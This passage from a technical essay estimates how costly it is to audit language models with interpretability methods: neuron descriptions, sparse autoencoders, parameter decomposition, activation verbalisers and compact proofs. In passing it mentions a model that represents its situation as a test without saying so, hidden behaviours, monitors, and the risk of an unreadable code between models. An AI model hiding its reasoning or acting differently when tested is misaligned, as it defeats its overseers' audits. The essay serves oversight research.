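*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion that Goodfire published on 10 November, tests whether single neurons have single meanings in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The researchers grouped each neuron's important firings into modes, according to which other neurons caused them and which ones used the result. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. The researchers also write that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, a more cautious position than the essay's title.

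AI agents then wrote short descriptions of the neurons. Given a description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers also switched neurons off and put in strong activations predicted from their descriptions, which undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.

These descriptions are not yet accurate enough to serve as contracts. Suppose a neuron fires in 1% of passages, and the 5% error rate applies equally whether or not it fires. In 10,000 passages, an auditor relying on the description would correctly identify 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron, but would also wrongly pick out 495 of the 9,900 that don't. The auditor would therefore expect the neuron to fire about six times as often as it does.

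The descriptions work best for strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues argue that the weak ones matter little. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert activations on each pass through the model raised its loss by only 2.9%. But that increase is an average over ordinary text, so, like the error bounds for natural latents, it could hide a rare behaviour that depends on weak activations.

An auditor could also describe a neuron by its effect. In most language models, a neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to the information that passes to later layers. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the name "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a tool for cracking passwords, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description based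 on what activates the neuron doesn't mention John. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, but its output is the same in both cases.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's output means roughly the same thing in most layers, so an auditor wouldn't need a new vocabulary for each layer. These findings could shorten the half of a contract that says what a neuron guarantees, but the half that says when it fires would still have to cover both the password tool and the Gospel.

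Other work supports a return to neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders do. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), an auditor used neurons to help find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models through further training, a task for which a partial map of the neurons can be enough.

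### Partial descriptions and unexplained poles

Nanda also objects that while it may be possible to make sense of some of what a neuron does, it is hard to guarantee that the account is complete. In his example, as reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects forms part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one representing socks. Such combinations are a problem even if every neuron is described correctly, but incomplete descriptions are also a problem for neurons considered individually.

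Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Suppose a rare mode like this accounts for one in 1,000 of a neuron's firings. An auditor who reads 100 firings chosen at random has about a 10% chance of seeing it, and would need to read about 3,000 for a 95% chance. The auditor also has to choose texts in which the mode can appear. testingthewaters (2026) recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that one original purpose of this research was to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. Ordinary text may contain few such situations, so a description that fits ordinary text perfectly could still fail in one of them.

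In a network with a million poles, 2–4% with no description at all is 20,000 to 40,000 poles. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, so the same share of its poles would be roughly 65,000 to 130,000. This hardly matters for many purposes. A developer who wants to know why a model gave a strange answer, for example, will often find the reason among the poles that have descriptions. But an auditor who wants to show that a model never does some harmful thing can't skip the other poles without evidence that they are irrelevant to it, and that evidence can't come from descriptions, because these poles have none.

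Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center gives a much lower estimate than Cammarata. He wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. The two figures must be percentages of different things. Researchers could know what most neurons respond to and still not know how the network combines them to write a program or refuse a request.

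### Whether explanations get cheaper

Cammarata also compares interpretability to a jigsaw puzzle or a crossword, in which each answer makes the others easier. As researchers identify more of a network's neurons, the known neurons around an unknown one limit what it could mean. He adds that bigger models have narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise.

If he is right, the work of describing all of a network's neurons could grow more slowly than their number, even though the auditor examines every one. Suppose that each doubling of the number of explained neurons reduces the work needed for the next explanation by 13%. The total work then grows as the number of neurons to the power of 0.8, so a network with twice as many neurons takes about 1.74 times as much work to describe. The saving lasts only while explanations keep getting easier. Each one requires at least some computation to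 write and test, and once the work per explanation falls to that minimum, the total grows linearly with the number of neurons.

Crosswords are a slightly misleading comparison, because their answers are guaranteed to fit together and a wrong one will eventually cause a conflict. A wrong description of a neuron may fit the descriptions of neighbouring neurons well enough that nobody notices the error, and then mislead whoever uses it to explain the next neuron. To measure how earlier explanations affect later ones, researchers would have to record how much effort it takes to explain a neuron to a fixed accuracy when they have mapped 10%, 50% and 90% of the network.

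*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs to keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. The table covers the models without experts.

| Family | Sizes compared (parameters) | Growth in parameters | Growth in neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 100 times | 20.5 times |
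| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 23 times | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 7 times | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 4 times | 1.4 times |

inneratom-ai presents the rising numbers as a challenge to Cammarata, and they do show that bigger models involve more neurons in each prediction. For audit costs they are fairly encouraging, since the growth is sublinear in every family. The largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest and needs about 20 times as many per token. But that still comes to 286,000 neurons for a single token, and other tokens use other neurons. The sublinear growth would help an auditor who is investigating one output, whereas a claim about every possible output involves all the neurons.

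Cammarata suggests that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts people care about most, because a concept like deception is hard to pick out from many unlabelled neurons. If so, an auditor would have to understand the whole network even to check a narrow claim.

The work needed for a full map also depends heavily on the neurons that researchers leave until last. These are probably the hardest, since the easy ones already have descriptions. Suppose that 97% of a million poles take one unit of work each to explain and the other 3% take 100 units each. The easy poles take 970,000 units and the hard ones 3 million, so the hard ones account for about three quarters of the work. Whether the total grows more slowly than the network would then depend mainly on whether the share of hard poles shrinks as models get bigger.

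## Splitting a trained network into readable components

If a network's features overlap across its neurons, as the superposition hypothesis holds, better labels for the neurons won't separate the features. Since 2023 researchers have therefore trained extra models that break a finished network's activations, or its weights, into parts that are easier to read. Using these parts in an audit takes work to find them as well as to describe them, and the auditor needs some assurance that they belong to the network and aren't just a product of the method.

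### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder takes in the activations at one place in a model, a list x of d numbers, and rewrites it as a sum of a few features from a much longer list, called the dictionary:

f = ReLU(Ax + b), x′ = Df + c.

A and D are tables of weights, and b and c are lists of constants. Each column of D is one feature's direction, and f records how strongly each feature is present. Training minimises the average of

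L = ‖x − x′‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

over a very large number of activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the autoencoder for using many features at once, and the researcher sets the balance with λ. Some versions drop the penalty and simply keep the k strongest features. Researchers then describe the features in the same way as neurons.

The researcher also chooses the size of the dictionary. Published autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B have 32,768 features, eight for each of the 4,096 numbers in the activations, and about 268 million weights. Using one autoencoder for each of the model's 32 layers takes about a million features and 8.6 billion weights, slightly more weights than the model has. The model has about 459,000 neurons, so an auditor who switches from neurons to these features has more than twice as many parts to describe.

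To measure how much an autoencoder misses, researchers replace x with x′ in the model and see how much worse it predicts text. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time usually made a model only about as good as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. He thought few people outside the field realised this, because papers reported the damage on a scale that made it look small. With a 16-million-feature autoencoder inserted at a single layer, GPT-4 did about as well as a model trained with 10% of its computation.

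An auditor could describe all 16 million features without explaining how GPT-4 differs from a version trained with a tenth of the computation. That difference could easily include rare abilities.

### Transcoders, crosscoders and attribution graphs

An autoencoder describes the activations at one point but doesn't show how the model computed them. A transcoder learns to predict the output of a layer of neurons from its input, again using only a few features at a time, so its features can stand in for the neurons. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and contributes to the output of that layer and every later one. A crosscoder takes in the activations of several layers and reconstructs them all from one shared dictionary, so a feature that persists through ten layers appears once instead of once in each of ten separate autoencoders.

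Sharing features reduces the number of descriptions but takes more computation. For a model with 32 layers, separate transcoders need 32 sets of output weights. A cross-layer transcoder with the same number of features per layer needs 32 + 31 + … + 1 = 528. With 64 layers it needs 2,080, so doubling the depth roughly quadruples the number of sets.

Researchers use transcoders to draw attribution graphs, which show how a model arrived at its answer to one prompt. They replace the neurons with transcoder features, calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer, and remove the weak links. A person then groups the remaining features by meaning and tests the groups by suppressing or strengthening them. When Anthropic's researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas.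 The Texas features then combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin".

In 2025 the same researchers reported that their graphs gave a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Understanding one graph took a person a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words. At three hours each, 1,000 prompts would take about a year and a half of full-time work and produce about 250 satisfying accounts. AI systems can now do much of that work. But each graph covers a single prompt, and the next prompt may combine the same features differently, so the work an audit takes depends on the number of prompts as well as the size of the model.

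### Whether the features belong to the network

When Anthropic first split a small model into features in 2023, it found that it could adjust the level of detail by changing the size of the dictionary, the set of features. According to *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, a small dictionary gives a coarse view that is easier to understand, and a large one reveals subtler properties. This is convenient for exploring a model, but an auditor who has to account for every part needs to know when the list of features is complete.

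Larger dictionaries tend to split features. One feature for chemistry might become separate features for acids, metals and drugs, then even narrower ones. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 features on the same small model. Nearly all the features were in use at both sizes, and further checks showed that the larger dictionaries were splitting existing features instead of finding new ones. They point out that a large enough transcoder could memorise the training data by giving every piece of text its own feature.

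Features can also absorb one another. Suppose a dictionary has a feature for poisons and another for arsenic. When a text mentions arsenic, the autoencoder's penalty is smaller if the arsenic feature represents both meanings and the poison feature stays off. The description "fires on poisons" is then wrong about arsenic. An auditor who checks it by reading texts on which the poison feature fires won't notice the error, because those texts don't include the ones about arsenic.

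Two dictionaries of the same size can differ as well. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that autoencoders trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B with the same data, but from different random starting points, shared only about 30% of their features. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, written for lay readers, says that different teams got different maps of the same model and that features often turned out vaguer than they had seemed. For example, a feature labelled "God" might fire on any awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God.

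A readable feature isn't necessarily one that the network learned. In 2025, Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on transformers whose weights were still random. Automated tests of how well plain-language descriptions fit the resulting features gave scores similar to those for trained models. Text has structure of its own, and some of it remains after the text passes through a network with random weights.

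Autoencoders also treat each feature as a single direction, but some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Suppose a model stores the time of day as a point on a circle and the autoencoder can use only one feature at a time. With 8 evenly spaced features, the average squared error is about 5% of the point's squared length. With 80, it is about 0.05%. Greater accuracy therefore requires more features, although two coordinates would record the time exactly. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) likewise criticizes sparse dictionaries for often leaving the geometry of their features unexplained.

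Autoencoders can still be useful for finding a suspicious feature to investigate, but it is hard to treat a dictionary as a list of the network's parts, because another researcher could produce a different one that is just as good.

### Circuits in plain neurons

Arora and colleagues questioned whether a second network is necessary. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "are" after "The parents". For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs of sentences to estimate how much each neuron or autoencoder feature affected the choice. They kept the most influential ones as the circuit, set everything else to its average activation, and tested the result on 40 new pairs.

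Their measure of success, faithfulness, is

(score of the circuit alone − score with everything ablated) / (score of the whole model − score with everything ablated).

The score is the model's preference for the right verb over the wrong one. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit scores as well as the whole model. They also ablated the circuit and kept the rest of the model, which should give a faithfulness of 0 if the circuit is complete.

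Circuits of about 200 neurons came close to perfect on both tests and were about as small as circuits made of autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had treated a layer's output as if it were the neurons, but that output is already a mixture of the neurons' activations. Using the activations themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better way of estimating influence removed the remaining difference in size. It scores every neuron with one backward pass, a calculation that works back through the network from the output, whereas ablating the neurons one at a time would take about 459,000 runs.

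The links between neurons were less sparse. Starting from the 1,000 most influential neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 links to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%. A person can read a list of 200 neurons, but not one of 100,000 links.

They also repeated the Dallas example. Their automatic search returned 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. Adjusting five of the groups changed the model's top answer in ways that fitted the groups' supposed roles. For instance, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. Adjusting the sixth group, which stood for the idea of a state, didn't change the top answer. They concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they have since built an automated system to group and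 describe the neurons.

Auditors can study neurons without extra training or reconstruction error, but neurons may be less sensitive for some jobs. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, though they steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. The 200-neuron circuit also covers only a single grammatical choice.

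### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into parts that add up to the originals. In the first version, from early 2025, each part contained as many numbers as the whole network has weights. Training made the parts sum to the network's weights while allowing only the few most influential parts to be active on each input. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, called that version impractical because it took too much computation and was too sensitive to its settings.

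The replacement splits each table of weights into simpler pieces. Each piece reads one direction in the incoming activations and writes to one direction in the outgoing ones. A table with 768 rows and 768 columns has 589,824 weights, but each piece can be stored as 1,536 numbers.

In 2026 Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues extended the method to a complete language model. For each token, an additional network estimates how important each piece is, as a number g from 0 to 1. The training procedure then multiplies the piece by some factor between g and 1, so it can switch an unimportant piece off wholly or partly but has to leave an essential one alone. Five terms make up the loss:

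- The model's predictions should stay the same when the procedure chooses those factors at random.
- They should also stay the same when it searches for the factors that do the most damage.
- As few pieces as possible should be important for any one token.
- Each piece should be important for as few tokens as possible, which encourages the method to break up pieces that do several jobs.
- The pieces should leave as little of the original weights unaccounted for as possible.

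These requirements discourage splitting. Suppose the method divides one mechanism into ten narrow pieces and marks only one as important on each input. In training, the other nine will often be partly on, which makes the mechanism's output too strong and the prediction worse.

The largest model split this way has four layers and 67 million parameters. The split covered about 28 million of them and left whole the tables that convert tokens to and from numbers. It allowed for 38,912 pieces but used only 9,972, and an average of 205 mattered for any one token. When the allowance was varied from half to four times that size, the number of pieces in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 by a slightly stricter count. An auditor could reasonably treat such a stable count as a fact about the network, unlike the number of features in a dictionary.

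The method also finds parts in attention layers, where autoencoders and transcoders have had trouble. One attention head in the model mostly attends to the previous token, but Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to a pair of parts that spans several heads. Removing the pair's contribution stopped all of those heads from attending to recent tokens, so a description of the single head would have covered only some of the mechanism.

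The pieces fall far short of fully accounting for the model. With all of them fully on, they perform as well as a version of the model trained with 82% of the computation. With only the important ones on, that falls to 8–12%, depending on the threshold for importance. Bushnaq and colleagues say this compares well with the 10% for GPT-4, because they replaced a whole model rather than one layer, though the two models may not be comparable. Some pieces seemed to have two unrelated functions, one when their activation was positive and another when it was negative.

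More worrying for an auditor, pieces marked unimportant for an input can matter a great deal in the wrong combination. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the predictions moved from the original model's, on a scale where 0 means no change. The value was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for the most damaging combination, and 25.3 after 160 steps. They argue that complete robustness to such a search wouldn't necessarily be desirable. Still, an auditor can't yet ignore these pieces and be sure that they don't affect the answer.

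### How the number of parts grows

Arora and colleagues used automated descriptions of Llama 3.1 8B's neurons, which cost about 4.6 cents per neuron to produce. If every kind of part cost the same to describe, the totals would be as follows.

| Model and type of part | Number of parts | Cost of descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 67-million-parameter model, pieces of weights | 9,972 | $460 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, neurons | 459,000 | $21,000 |
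| Llama 3.1 8B, one autoencoder per layer | 1.05 million | $48,000 |
| GPT-4, autoencoder for one layer | 16 million | $740,000 |

These sums are small compared with the cost of training a leading model, but they pay only for a first description of each part. The assurance an audit needs would cost much more.

The rows don't show a growth rate because they mix different methods and levels of accuracy. A rough estimate is possible for autoencoders with a fixed ratio of eight features per number in the activations. If a model's depth and width (the length of its activations) both double, it has about eight times as many parameters but only four times as many features, so the number of features grows as the two-thirds power of the number of parameters. Each feature's direction is also twice as long, so the autoencoders' own weights grow eightfold. The work of describing the features would then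 grow more slowly than the number of parameters, while the compute needed to train the autoencoders on a fixed amount of text would grow in proportion to it.

This estimate is probably too low for an audit, which needs a fixed level of accuracy. When OpenAI researchers trained the GPT-4 autoencoder, they found that larger models need more features to reach the same reconstruction error. An autoencoder also needs more text to learn rare features.

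One 67-million-parameter model isn't enough to establish how the number of pieces in a parameter decomposition grows with model size. A model the size of Llama 3.1 8B would have about 2.5 million pieces if the number grows in proportion to the weights, or about 425,000 if it grows with depth times width. Even within the small model, the number of pieces in use ranged from 848 to 3,709 across layers of the same size.

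There also seem to be no published figures on how the work needed to describe one part to a fixed accuracy changes as models grow. Without them, nobody can tell whether the total work grows more slowly than the model. A team could begin by splitting models of different sizes from one family with the same method and recording the work needed to reach the same accuracy on each.

### Reading activity without listing the parts

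Some of the teams that developed these methods have since turned to other work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported on 3 December that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining models by decomposing them. Over the previous year, the team had come to favour research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Smith, Neel Nanda and six colleagues described a similar change by Google DeepMind's team in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025.

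Lindsey writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but most of his reasons for not pursuing one concern urgency. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss more. Anthropic also needs to investigate specific incidents in which its models misbehaved, which doesn't require a description of every component.

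The change suggests that two leading AI companies don't expect a component-by-component audit to be ready in time to help with the models they are building now. It doesn't show that such an audit is impossible, and Goodfire continues to work on both neurons and parameter decomposition.

Translating activations into text has proved more tractable. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes two language models trained to do this. The verbaliser takes an activation from a middle or late layer of the model under study and writes a few paragraphs about it. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and tries to recover the activation. Training reduces the squared error between the original and recovered activations, so the verbaliser does better when its text captures more of the information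 in the activation.

That objective alone wouldn't keep the text readable, because the two models could end up using a code that people can't read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore started both models on ordinary summaries of text and penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far. The summaries accounted for 30–40% of the variation in the activations, and further training raised this to 60–80%. The improvement was roughly proportional to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each gain of the same size takes several times as much training as the last.

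The method helped Anthropic audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The method's explanations suggested that the model was persistently representing the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with answers still in the original language. The explanations also revealed cases in which the model seemed to represent its situation as a test, though its output did not mention this.

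The verbaliser sometimes invents details. Given a text about a historical dynasty, it may name a king the text never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so auditors read the explanations for themes and check them by other means. In one check, the researchers edited an explanation to change the planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", then converted that edit into a change in the activations. The model changed its rhyme about half the time. Lindsey says that Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools on its models in use, but that the tools aren't reliable enough to be the main defence.

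In this kind of audit, the verbaliser is as large as the model it describes, so if each explanation is 200 tokens long, explaining every token of a conversation takes roughly 200 times as much computation as producing the conversation did. The amount of text an auditor must read depends on the number and length of the conversations, not on the number of neurons in the model. The human time needed could stay almost constant as models grow, which has not been achieved with any list of components.

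This is possible because the auditor examines only what the model does in those conversations. The explanations come from one layer and miss 20–40% of the variation in its activations. They can reveal a harmful plan while the model is forming it, but they may show no sign of an ability that the model doesn't use in any of the conversations.

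## Audit cost measured as the length of a proof

Researchers rarely measure how much work an auditor still has to do after getting a description of a network's parts, so it is hard to tell how much work the description saves. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to measure the remaining work in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They turn an explanation of a network into a proof that the network reaches at least a certain accuracy, then count the computation needed to check the proof. A good explanation should make the proof short and the guaranteed accuracy high.

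An auditor can always prove a network's accuracy by brute force, running it on every possible input and counting the right answers. This gives an exact figure without any understanding of the network, but it takes the most computation. Running the network on half the inputs takes half the computation and can guarantee at most 50% accuracy, since the network might fail on all the others. Understanding the network helps if it gives a better guarantee than brute force for the same amount of computation.

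Each proof combines a program, which calculates a lower bound on the network's accuracy from its weights, with a mathematical argument that this bound is valid for any weights. The argument is short and written only once, so the length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program carries out. A wrong explanation leads to a low bound rather than a false guarantee, because the argument doesn't assume that the explanation is right.

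### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to read a list of k = 4 whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴ possible lists, or about 16.8 million. Each network had a single attention head, no neurons and about 8,300 parameters. Their average accuracy was 99.92%.

The attention head gives each number in the list a weight, and the weights add up to 1. It then raises each number's score as a possible answer in proportion to that weight. Increasing a number by one multiplies its weight relative to the others by about 3.4. In the list 50, 49, 49, 49, the 50 gets about 53% of the weight, and in 50, 40, 40, 40 it gets nearly all of it. The last number also affects the output without going through the head, but this effect is small.

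Brute force takes about 140 trillion operations. The cheaper proofs save work by using facts about how the network operates.

The "cubic" proof uses the fact that the head's output is a weighted average, so the effect of a mixed list lies between the effects of simpler ones. If the network gets 50, 3, 3, 20 and 50, 7, 7, 20 right, along with a few similar lists, it must also get 50, 3, 7, 20 right. The program therefore considers only lists with at most three different numbers, namely the largest, the last and one other. There are at most 64³ (about 262,000) such combinations, and the program assumes the least favourable order for each. This proof takes about 34 million operations, roughly 4 million times fewer than brute force, and guarantees 95.3% accuracy on average.

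The "sub-cubic" proofs can't cover every combination of three numbers, so they cover two at a time and use the worst case for the third. This works reasonably well because a number far below the largest gets so little weight that its exact value hardly matters. The best of these proofs takes about 2 million operations and guarantees 70.2%.

The bound drops because worst cases chosen separately may be impossible together. Suppose the right answer's lead over the others is the sum of two terms. The terms are 0 and 8 when the largest number is 10, and 8 and 0 when it is 50. The lead is 8 in both cases, but a program that takes the lowest value of each term separately and adds them gets 0. Gross and colleagues largely avoid this by moving the part of the second term that depends on the largest number into the first term before looking for the worst case. Without this step, the bound is only 34.9%.

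### Why a less faithful explanation gives a weaker bound

Every explanation leaves something out, and a proof based on it must assume that the omitted part does as much harm as possible. Gross and colleagues' explanation treats attention as depending only on how large a number is. This is nearly right, since this pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest in the table of attention scores. Some of their proofs keep only the main pattern and bound the rest. Among networks checked with the same proof of this kind, those with a more dominant main pattern tended to get better bounds.

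The attention scores come from multiplying four tables of weights together. Simplifying their product introduces only a small error. Simplifying each table before multiplying would take less computation, but the proof would then have to assume that the four errors combine in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the error is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof no longer guarantees anything useful.

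### Longer lists

Gross and colleagues applied the same proofs to 604 more networks, most of them trained on longer lists of numbers from 0 to 63. The operation counts below come from figures rounded to the nearest power of two.

| Numbers in the list | Brute force, operations | Cubic proof, operations | Cubic proof, accuracy bound | Sub-cubic proof, operations | Sub-cubic proof, accuracy bound |
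|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 34 million | 95.3% | 2.1 million | 70.2% |
| 5 | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ | 67 million | 94.1% | 4.2 million | 70.5% |
| 10 | 7.7 × 10²⁵ | 270 million | 91.4% | 8.4 million | 67.4% |
| 20 | 3.6 × 10⁴⁴ | 540 million | 88.4% | 17 million | 56.1% |

For lists of 20, brute force would take about 10²¹ times as much computation as training GPT-3, while the cubic proof takes less than two minutes. This is the same kind of reduction as in the example of forty switches. But the networks themselves barely grow, from about 8,300 parameters to 8,800, so the table shows how computation grows with the number of possible inputs rather than with the size of the network. The bounds also get weaker as the lists get longer, so the level of assurance isn't fixed.

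A bound on accuracy is also much weaker than a claim that something never happens. For lists of four, a 95.3% guarantee leaves about 790,000 lists on which the network might be wrong, although it gets only about 13,000 wrong. In an interview (Filan, 2025, *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*), Gross says the same method can target claims about every input, because it already looks for the worst case within each group of inputs, but the bounds might be much worse.

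### Networks with neurons

The networks that find the largest number have no neurons. Neurons are harder to summarise because their outputs aren't simple sums of their inputs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies networks with a layer of 512 neurons. These networks add two numbers from 0 to 58 and subtract 59 if the result is 59 or more, so 40 + 30 gives 11. Earlier researchers had worked out what goes into the layer and what comes out, but checked what it does in between only by trying every input.

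Yip and colleagues found that the layer approximates an integral. For each of a few frequencies w, and for each possible answer c, it roughly calculates

∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)),

where φ runs from −π to π. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. Each neuron contributes the area of one rectangle under the curve, much as students estimate an integral by hand. A program can read the rectangles' positions and widths from the weights and calculate how far their total could be from the true integral.

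Checking the layer by brute force takes time proportional to the number of weights times the number of inputs. The new method takes time proportional to their sum. With 65,536 weights and 3,481 inputs, each a pair of numbers, brute force takes about 228 million steps and the new method about 69,000, ignoring constant factors.

The guarantee is loose, however. In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the real error was 3–5% of the integral's typical size, while the proven bound was 48–70%. The proof adds up the worst error for each rectangle, but many of these errors cancel. It also covers only the layer's approximation of the integral, so it doesn't establish how many sums the whole network gets right.

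*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) proves bounds on accuracy for networks with neurons. The networks' main task was to combine two reshuffles of five objects into the single reshuffle with the same effect. There are 120 reshuffles and so 14,400 ordered pairs. The paper's verification program builds an idealised network that follows the researchers' explanation exactly. Because this network is symmetrical, running it once is enough to check it on every pair. The program then calculates a bound on how far the real network's scores can be from the ideal ones. Wherever the right answer leads by more than this bound in the idealised network, the real network must be right too.

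With m neurons and G reshuffles, brute force takes time proportional to mG³, and the proof takes time proportional to mG². The formulas differ by a factor of G, which is 120 here, but brute force actually took 2.20 seconds and the proof took 0.75.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues trained 100 networks, and their proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them. It guaranteed nothing for about half of the 100. The researchers inspected the failures and found that many of those networks deviated from the proposed explanation. An auditor therefore can't assume that an explanation of one network will apply to another with the same design and task.

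Wu, Jaburi and colleagues also tested an older explanation of these networks, and it gave a bound of 0% for all 100. Its proponents had supported it by changing parts of a network and observing the effects. But Wu, Jaburi and colleagues got similar results when they made the same changes to a network for which the explanation couldn't be true, so those tests were weak evidence. A failed proof is also fairly weak evidence against an explanation, because the proof may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions.

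### Noise, estimates and automatic checking

Gross told Filan that the biggest obstacles to proofs about larger networks involve noise, the many small effects that cancel out on average. A proof has to show that they do cancel. For example, random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so features stored along them interfere very little. But to prove this for a particular set of directions, a program has to compare every pair, which takes about 500 billion comparisons for a million directions. Gross says that a faster general method would require solving open problems in theoretical computer science. Another option is to arrange the directions systematically so that a short argument covers them all. He was also advising projects that retrain networks to suppress noise, and he hadn't met an obstacle that seemed fundamental.

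Auditors could also settle for a good estimate instead of a guarantee. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), the Alignment Research Center estimates a network's average output without running it on any inputs. The method starts from a description of the inputs' distribution, including their averages and how they vary together, and calculates how each layer changes that description. The Center proved that for networks with random weights, a fixed number of layers and n neurons per layer, the method can be faster than sampling by a factor of n if the required error is at most about 1/n. In experiments with 256 neurons per layer, the method was sometimes over 100 times as efficient as sampling.

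The advantage grew for rarer events, where random sampling does worst. But the weights were random, so the method doesn't yet handle the structure that training creates. Very deep networks also remain an open problem.

Existing software can also produce guarantees without a person devising a proof for each network. Hadad, Katz and Bassan used it in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) to find circuits in small image classifiers. Each circuit provably gives nearly the same output as the whole network on a set of images and on every slight variation of them. Finding one took between 3 and 50 minutes on average, depending on the classifier, while finding a circuit tested only on samples took less than a second. Only 10–47% of the circuits tested on samples agreed with the network on all the slight variations.

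*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) formally bounds how far autoencoders and transcoders can depart from the language models they describe. The bounds are computed one layer at a time because the software can't yet handle a full model.

### How hard it is to find a circuit

Finding an explanation can take much more work than checking one. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies how hard different searches are in the worst case for layered neural networks.

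One search is for a small sufficient circuit, which is a set of at most u neurons, for a given u, that produces the network's answer on a given input when all the other neurons are switched off. Adolfi and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete. No known method solves every case of such a problem in time that grows as a fixed power of its size, and most computer scientists think none exists. The problem remains hard for shallow networks, and even finding a circuit close to the smallest possible size is hard.

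The problem is harder still if the circuit has to work on every input. An auditor can check a circuit for one input by running it once, but checking it for all inputs is itself hard.

A less demanding search, for a quasi-minimal circuit, is easy. Such a circuit gives the right answer and contains at least one neuron that it can't do without. An auditor puts the neurons in any order and switches them off from the start of the list. The answer is right with none switched off and, assuming that an empty network gets it wrong, wrong with all of them off, so at some point switching off one more neuron changes a right answer into a wrong one. Halving the range at each step finds such a point in about 19 runs for the 459,000 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. The neurons still on just before that point form the circuit, though thousands of them may do nothing useful.

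Adolfi and colleagues also considered redundancy, meaning whether the network's answer stays the same no matter which j or fewer neurons in a given set are switched off. Checking this is intractable in general but manageable if the set is small, as with the nine neurons for the plural "-s".

These results mean that no efficient method is likely to work on every network. But the proofs use networks constructed to be difficult, and trained networks may be easier. Similarly, no method can find every bug in every program, yet Infer is useful on the programs people actually write. Searches for a circuit on a single input can also be translated into logic problems for which good solvers exist.

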